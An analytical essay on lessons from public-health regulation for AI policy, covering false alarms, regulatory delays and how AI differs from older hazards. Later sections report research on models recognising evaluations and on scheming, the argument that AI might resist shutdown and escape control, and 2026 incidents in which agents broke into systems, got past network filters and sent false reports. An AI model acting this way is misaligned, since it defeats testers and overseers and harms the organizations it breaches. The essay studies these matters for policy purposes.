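Neustadt and Fineberg suggested an automatic trigger partly because Sencer might have feared that budget officials or a campaigning White House would block a later decision. An AI company faces pressure from competitors instead, and Anthropic's change shows that a company can remove a trigger it set for itself. Anthropic has a point that a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others carry on. As with cigarette advertising on television, a trigger meant to hold under competition would need a law or a binding agreement among developers.

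Whoever sets the trigger also has to allow time for the response. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours and safeguards take eight months to build. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will quadruple in that time, so work has to start when models reach 25 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, work has to start at about 15 hours. Governments could begin some of this work now by training inspectors and drafting emergency powers, and would lose little if the danger never arrived. Blocking a release would need stronger evidence, such as a dangerous test result that independent laboratories had replicated.

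Neustadt and Fineberg acknowledged that nobody could tell how deadly a new influenza was until people somewhere had died of it. A government can wait for that evidence if the first deaths are few. If the first serious AI accident could be a catastrophe, officials have to act on test results instead of waiting for deaths, and they will sometimes restrict a model that would never have hurt anyone. Such mistakes would make the next warning harder to believe. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists trusted, and that it had lost that trust because of the swine flu programme.

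## Hindsight, false alarms and the choice of cases

Apart from swine flu and saccharin, most of the public-health cases people cite in arguments about AI are warnings that proved right. Historians still quote the 1922 letter about lead dust because leaded petrol did harm city children. If another chemist wrote to the Public Health Service that year about something harmless, hardly anyone would know. Choosing cases by how they turned out, which statisticians call selection on the outcome, can produce a false lesson even if every case is true.

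Suppose, with invented figures, that scientists issue 200 warnings about new products over fifty years and that 40 of them prove right.

| | Warning was right | Warning was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Government acted | 20 | 60 |
| Government did not act | 20 | 100 |

A historian who looks for ignored warnings that proved right will find 20, and a critic of regulation who looks for needless restrictions will find 60. Each could write an accurate book about those cases, but a reader of either book could not tell that one warning in five was right.

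The historian's book leaves out the mistaken warnings that governments ignored, so it makes acting on every warning look better than it may have been. Acting on every warning would have prevented 20 missed hazards but added 100 false alarms, so it would have been worthwhile only if the average missed hazard did more than five times as much harm as the average false alarm (100 ÷ 20). If governments had ignored only 5 mistaken warnings instead of 100, the book would be exactly the same, but acting on every warning would have been worthwhile even if a missed hazard did only a third as much harm as a false alarm. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how many mistaken warnings governments ignored, which is the hardest number to find because people seldom write the history of a warning that came to nothing. The argument from drug lag has a similar weakness if it rests on a list of good medicines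 that arrived late.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a single case. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants who were told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than those who were not, and asking them to ignore what they knew made little difference. A reader who knows what lead did to children may likewise judge the 1925 committee too harshly.

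### Collections of missed hazards

The best-known collection is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). It covers fourteen hazards, all of them missed, including radiation, asbestos and CFCs, the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged. Industry had a strong incentive to supply good examples, so the lack of them is some evidence that clear false alarms are rare, although the editors decided what was suitable.

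The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), covers a wider range of cases. According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, five of its stories show the benefits of responding quickly to a warning. The volume still favours precaution. One chapter, *More or less precaution?*, attributes resistance to vested interests and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence. That describes Kehoe well, but not Wardell, who opposed the FDA's caution because he thought it was harming patients.

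### The 88 alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases of the opposite kind by collecting 88 that critics of regulation had described as overreactions. The chapter draws on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's 2007 article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

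They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it passed two tests. A regulator must have acted on a suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a label. Later evidence must also have given at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk was absent. They relied on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles. Their full list gives these totals:

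| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were the swine flu programme, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case disease ruined the harvest again.

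These results are a good reason to distrust lists of health scares. Hansen and Tickner took 28 of their cases at least partly from *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a list from the American Council on Science and Health, which has received money from industry. The list included nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form chemicals that cause cancer. US regulators reduced this real risk without banning the preservative. In 1978 the government ordered bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the chemicals.

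The 88 cases are accusations that critics chose to make, not a sample of all regulations, so they don't show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", their term for missed hazards, but their method cannot support that comparison because nobody counted missed hazards in the same way.

The number of false alarms also depends on the standard of proof, because a harmless product can remain under suspicion indefinitely, while a missed hazard eventually produces victims. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If every unsettled case proved harmless, the total could rise from 4 to as many as 36, though some of those cases would still not qualify because no regulator acted.

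Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected that the 2007 article labelled many uncertain risks "real". For example, it treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. He thought such criteria could make even a non-existent risk look real. The published list gives him some support, because it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk although the FDA regards it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their verdicts so that others could check them.

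They also exclude some costly mistakes by requiring a regulator to have acted. They class Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, as an unregulated alarm. No official banned it, but its maker withdrew it in 1983 while facing lawsuits over birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under another name. American women had no approved drug for morning sickness in the thirty years between.

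They may also underestimate the harm from the false alarms they accept. They write that the harm was mainly economic, apart from the deaths and injuries from the swine flu vaccine, and that delaying irradiation had little impact on consumers because better hygiene could achieve the same result. But they also cite an official estimate that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice its costs, largely because it kills bacteria that cause food poisoning. People who fell ill from food that irradiation would have made safe are as hard to identify as patients who died waiting for a drug.

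### How often warnings prove right

A fairer sample would include warnings listed before their outcomes were known. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this by using controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 book. Mazur waited a generation, so he could judge many of them with better evidence. He found that 18 of 31 warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources.

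That is 58 per cent, though even if the 31 were a random sample of all warnings, the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent. The sample was not random. Lawless chose warnings that had become public controversies, and his list could not include hazards that nobody noticed. Even so, the figure is better evidence than a collection of disasters, and it suggests that serious public warnings were neither mostly foolish nor nearly always right.

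Warnings from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were valid more often than warnings from officials or campaigners. Heavy promotion or news coverage made no difference to how often warnings were valid. Many warnings about AI come from scientists at the companies that build it, who fit neither group well.

Mazur's verdicts also required judgement. In 1959, the US government warned that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. The account of his book in Resources lists the warning as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner class it as unsettled.

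### A random sample of risks

The choice of cases also affects the common claim that Europe regulates risks earlier than America does. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) objected that earlier comparisons relied on a few prominent cases. They pooled 403 published lists of risks, reduced them to 2,878 distinct environmental, health and safety risks, and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the rules were equal or too hard to compare.

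The average over the whole period was close to zero. Europe became slightly stricter than the United States after about 1990, but by 2004 the gap was less than 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1. For 33 risks, the two were equally strict throughout, including 12 for which the researchers found no regulation on either side. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarize a later book by some of the same researchers and conclude that both sides apply precaution occasionally and selectively.

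Europe looks more cautious than America if a writer compares rules on genetically modified food, but less cautious if the writer compares rules on alcohol, tobacco and drugs. The EU's AI Act is not good evidence of a general European habit of caution, and such a habit does not explain why the Act passed.

Random sampling removed only some of the bias. Most of the lists came from academic studies of how people perceive risks, so a danger that no researcher had asked about could not be sampled. Hammitt and colleagues also compared the wording of laws rather than their enforcement, and gave small risks the same weight as large ones. They did not record when people first learned of each risk, so their study cannot show whether either government acted too late.

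### How long governments took

The table gives approximate delays for some of the cases already described.

| Case | First credible warning | First binding rule | Years | What triggered the rule | Who held the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, US | 1961 | 1962 | 1 | Press coverage of Kelsey | Doctors abroad |
| Sewage in London's water | 1849 | 1852 | 3 | Complaints about dirty, costly water | Snow, who published it |
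| Untested medicines, US | 1933 | 1938 | 5 | Deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide | Nobody had tested the product |
| Cigarettes, US | 1950 | 1965 | 15 | The Surgeon General's report | Independent scientists, later also the companies |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 | 33 | A government study | Factory inspectors |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1922 | 1973 | 51 | New EPA powers and catalytic converters | Mostly industry-funded scientists until 1965 |
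| PFOA in tap water, US | 1961 | 2024 | 63 | Lawsuits and the health study they produced | DuPont |
| Coal dust, US | About 1850 | 1969 | About 120 | A mine explosion and a strike | Doctors |
| Saccharin, US (false alarm) | 1977 | 1977 | Under 1 | A study of rats | Government scientists |

The delays, excluding saccharin, range from one year to about 120, with a median of 24. The three shortest were in cases where the harm appeared within days or months. Corporate secrecy explains less of the delay than the tobacco and PFAS cases suggest, because doctors and inspectors had openly described the dangers of coal dust and asbestos. A law requiring companies to disclose their research would have done little to shorten the delays for coal dust and asbestos. In several cases a disaster, a lawsuit or a new legal power mattered more than the original warning.

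These patterns might not hold in a fairer sample. CFCs are a counterexample, because the United States acted within four years of the first clear warning even though the hazard was slow to show. The European Environment Agency dates that warning to 1974, though it allows that scientists may have missed earlier clues. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer. The same episode appears in the agency's collection of missed hazards and, as "destruction of the ozone layer", among the 88 alleged false alarms.

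The dates also depend heavily on judgement, so a writer can make a government look quick or negligent without getting any facts wrong. The delay for leaded petrol is 51 years if counted from the chemist's letter to the EPA's rule. It is about two years if the local bans of 1924 count as binding rules, and eight years if the first credible warning was Patterson's paper of 1965. If no warning was credible until 1979, when researchers had convincing evidence that low levels of lead harmed children's IQ, the EPA acted six years early. For PFOA, the delay shrinks from 63 years to 23 if it starts in 2001, when the EPA received DuPont's files. For cigarettes, it grows from 15 years to 59 if only the FDA's authority of 2009 counts as real regulation.

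### Other histories, other lessons for AI

Writers who look beyond public health reach different conclusions about AI, partly because they start from different cases. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, published in the Washington University Law Review in 2026, compares California's vetoed SB 1047 with old laws on steamboats, food and motor vehicles. Its argument relies mostly on the steamboats. In 1838, after the Moselle's boilers exploded, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, Congress ordered inspections without defining a safe boiler or a "suitable" lifeboat. In 1852, 33 days after another fatal wreck, it required pressure tests and licences for pilots. Local officials still enforced the rules unevenly, and in 1865 more than 1,700 people died on the overloaded Sultana. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871.

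The article concludes that AI law needs precise rules, technical experts and a central regulator, and that the 1871 law made another major reform of steamboat safety unnecessary. But in 1904 the steamer General Slocum caught fire in New York and more than 1,000 people died, weeks after a federal inspector had approved its rotten life preservers. The disaster shows that a central agency can set uniform standards and still fail to inspect carefully.

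The article's cases were also chosen because they were failures, either laws that did not prevent harm or laws that caused it, so they cannot show that first attempts at regulation usually fail. London's Water Act of 1852 was a first attempt that saved many lives, although the East London Company's later breach supports the article's point about enforcement. The article's example of harm caused by regulation is Britain's red flag law. It repeats the claim that a three-decade delay made the country lose its early lead in cars, but petrol cars existed for only about the last ten of those years.

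Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* uses cases from the same century but reaches a different conclusion. It opens with fears that now seem absurd, such as an Ohio school board's belief that railways were a device of Satan and warnings that passing trains would stop hens from laying. It advises governments to regulate a technology's effects rather than the technology itself, as they did when they controlled railway rates and protected workers. Choosing these fears is selection on the outcome in the other direction, because sensible people also feared boiler explosions and train crashes. The history also only partly supports the advice, since the steamboat laws specified how to build and test boilers, and in 1893 Congress required railways to fit automatic couplers and better brakes. Brookings also assumed that human-like AI was not advancing at an alarming pace, an assumption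 that is now much harder to defend.

*Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on social media, antitrust law, software liability and the sharing of information about cyberattacks. It warns that disputes over speech could destroy bipartisan agreement on AI, and that courts have never settled who pays when software injures someone. A history of asbestos would not draw attention to either problem. The paper's most useful case for AI is a federal scheme for reporting cyber threats. Many companies joined it, but few provided useful information. Airlines share more through an outside organization that removes names from their reports. This suggests that an AI incident law should protect companies that report honestly, whereas DuPont's small fine suggests that it should punish those that do not. The two lessons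 are compatible, but someone who studied only one of these cases might miss the other lesson.

Researchers can also study standards instead of disasters. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered to pay for case studies of how standards had developed in other industries, to inform standards for AI. Such studies can explain how an industry came to adopt safety rules, but they can't show how often similar efforts fail unless they also cover industries that tried to agree on rules and couldn't.

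Researchers could avoid much of this problem by listing serious warnings about AI now, with dates and probabilities, before anyone knows which are right. The list should include warnings that already look mistaken. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Hansen and Tickner's test would exclude this case because no regulator acted, so a list of AI warnings would need a broader definition of a false alarm.

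## How advanced AI differs from a contaminant, a drug or a disease

Even a complete list of past warnings would be a poor guide to AI if AI differs from older hazards in important ways. Most of the differences people cite are reasons against one kind of rule but for another, so few of them settle whether governments should act early and firmly.

### Speed, general use and free expression

Lead has not changed since 1922, but AI developers replace their best models within a year or so. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that several risks that were hypothetical when California passed SB 53, its disclosure law for frontier models, were documented within a year. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Singer and at least two of his co-authors worked on the California report that first proposed the law's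 approach, so they are not neutral judges of it, but the incidents are public. A statute that listed specific dangers in 2025 could easily have missed some of these risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Rapid change therefore favors early reporting duties over precise technical limits.

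Public health has dealt with fast change before. Influenza changes every year, and regulators let manufacturers update the vaccine without repeating the full trials. They can do this because they have decades of experience with such updates, which AI regulators do not have.

Nobody benefits from lead in tap water, and a drug usually treats a few conditions. A general-purpose model may help programmers, teachers and doctors at once, so a limit on the model takes some benefit away from all of them. This is a good argument against bans and blanket limits. But if thousands of firms build on one model, an error in it can reach hospitals, banks and schools on the same day. Regulators therefore have more reason to watch the few models that many other products depend on.

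Free-speech protections limit how American governments can regulate AI, though courts have not settled how far. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech. Even a disclosure law can fail if it makes a company explain its views on controversial speech. These limits weaken the case for letting officials approve what models may say, but they have little bearing on rules about what AI agents (models that take actions on a computer) may do, since breaking into a server is not protected speech.

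### Copying and competition between countries

A contaminant becomes diluted and patients use up a batch of pills, but a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Developers cannot recall weights once they are published, which strengthens the case for checking models before publication rather than relying on withdrawing a bad one later. Copying also makes a strict national rule less effective, because people can download models published abroad. Open release does help outside researchers, who can examine a model without asking the company.

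A virus copies itself, whereas an AI model's weights have so far spread mainly because people download them. But Anthropic has warned that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The article also says that the company listed existential risks to humanity in the prospectus for its share offering. Companies list many risks in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the listing is weak evidence of how likely those risks are.

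American children benefited when the United States took lead out of its petrol, whatever other countries did. A country that slows its own AI developers may gain less, because a model built elsewhere can still harm it and a rival may gain a military or economic advantage. President Trump often makes this argument, which is strong against one country halting development alone but much weaker against tests and incident reports, which take little time.

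His administration has not always acted as if every month of the American lead mattered. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese firms dependent on American hardware. David Victor, who in the Los Angeles Times proposed the nuclear industry's institute as a model for AI, points out that the United States and China dominate the field. An agreement would therefore need few parties now, but might need more if governments wait.

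### Harm without a unit

AI has no measure of danger comparable to a contaminant's concentration in parts per billion, so legislators use substitutes. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, uses the size of the business. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

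Under a bill that Anthropic is promoting, the government could block a model's release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Politico. This threshold is defined by harm, but an evaluator would have to estimate the risk for a model nobody had used yet, and there is no agreed way to do so. The lack of a standard unit of risk weakens the case for numerical limits. It also gives governments a reason to collect incident reports early, because nobody can develop a good measure without data.

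### Models that recognize a test

A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but an AI model can behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

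A model's ability to recognize tests undermines the statistics that make drug trials reassuring. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of real uses, but recognizes nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.1 per cent, and a regulator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures. A regulator who saw none would conclude, by the usual rule, with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, when the rate in real use is 1 per cent. If the model recognized every test, running more tests would not reveal the failures.

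Training a model to behave better can also make it more aware of being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often in its reasoning, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

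A pathogen can also evade tests without intending to. In 2006 Swedish researchers found a strain of chlamydia that lacked the stretch of DNA that two common tests were designed to detect. It had spread widely because infected people tested negative and got no treatment. Training that penalizes a model only for bad behaviour that tests detect could likewise favour bad behaviour that the tests miss.

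Models' ability to recognize tests weakens the case for relying on an exam before release, which is the central idea of an FDA for AI. It strengthens the case for monitoring models in use and for letting inspectors examine the models' internal workings, though that access may become less useful over time. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, said that as models become more powerful, the reasons for their actions are getting harder to understand.

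### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society can handle AI mostly with familiar tools. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI capabilities may keep increasing, perhaps with sudden jumps, but argue that AI changes society only after companies turn models into products, people adopt them and organizations change how they work. Electricity did little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it.

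Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024, which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. People use AI much more now, so the figures are out of date, but trying a tool is still much easier than reorganizing a business around it. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis.

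Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the fear of losing control of AI by separating capability from power. They argue that a very capable system can do catastrophic damage only if it also gains the power to act on the world. People who fear loss of control generally doubt that anyone could keep power from such a system, so they try to make its goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to limit what it can reach. They recommend audits, monitoring, minimal access to other systems and automatic cut-offs like those stock exchanges adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010.

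They also favour resilience, preparing society to absorb failures and recover from them. They want AI decentralized so that no single company's mistake can be disastrous. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating it in a few hands.

They do not oppose regulation. In meatpacking, mining and steamboats, companies neglected safety because other people bore the costs, and the race ended when regulation made the companies pay. They expect the same of AI, and point out that the cautious Waymo leads in self-driving cars while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and shut down. But they compare only four companies, and Tesla, which they also call aggressive, survived. They also exclude military AI, and with it much of the competition between countries.

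### The argument from irreversible harm

People who fear losing control of AI think this confidence rests on a way of learning that may not be available. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is comparable to Russian roulette. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at nearly every mental task.
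2. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off.
3. As systems improve, people find it harder to understand them, and tests become less reliable.
4. A system could therefore escape human control, and nobody might then be able to correct the mistake.

After Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people, Congress could still change the law. A severe enough AI disaster might leave nobody with the power to do that. Semafor writes that, if this is right, AI is the first technology for which people cannot rely on learning from past mistakes. It adds that few people expect anyone to be able to certify a model as truly safe.

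A clean record is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an unrecoverable disaster were 0.1 per cent a year, the world would have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years. If the annual risk were twenty times as high, at 2 per cent, the chance would still be 82 per cent. Ten safe years would therefore give people hardly any evidence about which figure was right.

This is a strong reason to act before a disaster if such a disaster is at all likely, but the argument does not show how likely it is. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, which is a personal judgement about a loosely defined outcome. The second step is also uncertain, because today's models may not have goals stable enough to make them resist shutdown consistently. Without some evidence of how likely the disaster is, the argument would justify stopping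 any technology that someone could imagine causing an unrecoverable disaster.

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether small failures will come before large ones. If they do, engineers and regulators can learn from them, much as they did from boiler explosions. But the small failures may never come if a system behaves well until it is capable enough to escape. That possibility is harder to dismiss because AI systems can recognize when they are being tested. The table shows what each side expects.

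| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | People who fear loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI change society? | Over decades, at different speeds in different sectors | Possibly very fast, once AI does most AI research |
| Can AI far outperform skilled people? | In a few tasks, but not in forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests | Yes, probably in nearly everything |
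| What will failures be like? | Limited and correctable | Larger over time, and perhaps unrecoverable |
| What should governments do? | Build resilience and regulate each sector | Set strict limits or halt frontier development before a disaster |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation that, in OpenAI's words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly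 to learn how the evaluation was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

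Both sides can find support in these events. The Hugging Face attack depended on poor isolation, which is an ordinary security failure, and the developers stopped it. The agents had been told to look for ways to break into systems, so their behaviour is weak evidence that models seek power of their own accord. But hundreds of agents cooperated in a way nobody had planned. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise mainly during deployment rather than development. The break-in is clear evidence against that claim, because it began in a company's own test and involved an unreleased model.

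A regulator that only approved releases could not have prevented it. The 1962 drug law closed a similar gap by requiring permission for trials as well as for sales.

### Whether the incidents led to new rules

An incident counts as a trigger if it leads to a measure that would otherwise have come later or not at all. By that test, the clearest responses came from the companies. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

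In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got past a network filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept delays after a failure, but each company decided for itself when to stop and resume.

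The table separates measures that were already under way from those that responded to the incidents.

| Measure | Date | Binding? | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Passed 2025, in force January 2026 | Yes | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Final by April 2026, in force January 2027 | Yes | None |
| Trump's order on pre-release review | June 2026 | No | None, signed before the July break-in |
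| Export controls on Anthropic's models | June 2026 | Yes | None, imposed before the July break-in |
| FRONTIER Act | Grew out of a June 2026 draft | Not passed | Began earlier |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Not passed | Direct response |
| Company pauses | August–September 2026 | No | Direct response |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | No | Probably a partial response |
| White House demand for incident reports | 9 October 2026 | Officials said so but named no penalty | Direct response to Anthropic's incidents |

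The state laws would have come without the incidents. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which requires annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). It follows the pattern that California legislators set before the incidents. The European Commission's new enforcement powers began in August, on a date the EU had set two years earlier. Officials imposed the export controls after researchers found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. They used an existing law to respond to a discovered weakness rather than an accident.

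The White House accord is harder to classify. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that the administration seemed to move towards lighter regulation even as concern about AI was rising. The accord has no formal way to enforce the controls and audits that the six companies promised. Londoño's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves important questions unanswered. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the accord could still gain some legal force, because voluntary commitments can affect what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

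Ten days later the Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials, told AI companies that reporting incidents and repairing the damage were "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the officials did not say how they would enforce this. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the group commissioned a report on AI risks at its first formal meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules. The group's 120-day term runs until mid-February 2027. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI companies, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) presents this as part of the pressure that followed the breaches. But Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

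The break-in led directly to at least two House bills. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes another bill, which would set security standards for AI agents. A person's warning can also prompt legislators to act. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation for a planned bipartisan Senate bill.

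Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, and AP found no consensus on which ideas would survive or whether federal rules should override state ones. It was too early to conclude that the incidents had failed to prompt legislation, because fewer than five months had passed since the break-in, and Congress took about eight months after the Elixir deaths to pass the 1938 drug law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and in one exit poll 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Much of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity and water, which people notice more easily than a break-in at a software platform.

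The incidents also lacked features that helped earlier disasters bring about reform. Reports of them described no deaths or injuries, so no parents could testify as some did after the Elixir. But a disaster can lead to reform without deaths. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it frightened the public and led nuclear firms to create their inspection institute within the year. Shortly before the accord, Victor wrote that probably no AI incident so far had been serious enough to inspire similar self-regulation. The accord proves him partly wrong, but it includes nothing like the nuclear firms' inspections of one another.

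The American government can act quickly on AI, as it did after a scandal over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. By 16 November the Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Officials may already have been preparing the rule. Unlike safety rules for AI companies, it closed a gap in existing export controls and served a rivalry with China that the administration already took seriously.

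A law written in response to an incident can also fail to cover it. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it. The 1938 drug law better addressed the incident that prompted it, because it required safety evidence that would have shown the Elixir was dangerous. Legislators who want to learn from small AI failures before a large one occurs should first check that their bills would have applied to the failures of 2026.

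### Which way each difference cuts

| Difference | Effect on the case for early, strong oversight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Weakens it for detailed limits, strengthens it for early reporting duties | Strong: risks went from hypothetical to documented within a year of SB 53 |
| General use and broad benefits | Weakens it for bans, strengthens it for oversight of widely used models | Moderate: the benefits are broad, but their size is uncertain |
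| Free expression | Weakens it for rules on what models say, with little effect on rules for agents' actions | Moderate: American courts have not settled the question |
| Copying and open release | Strengthens it for checks before publication, but makes national rules harder to enforce | Strong: developers cannot recall published weights |
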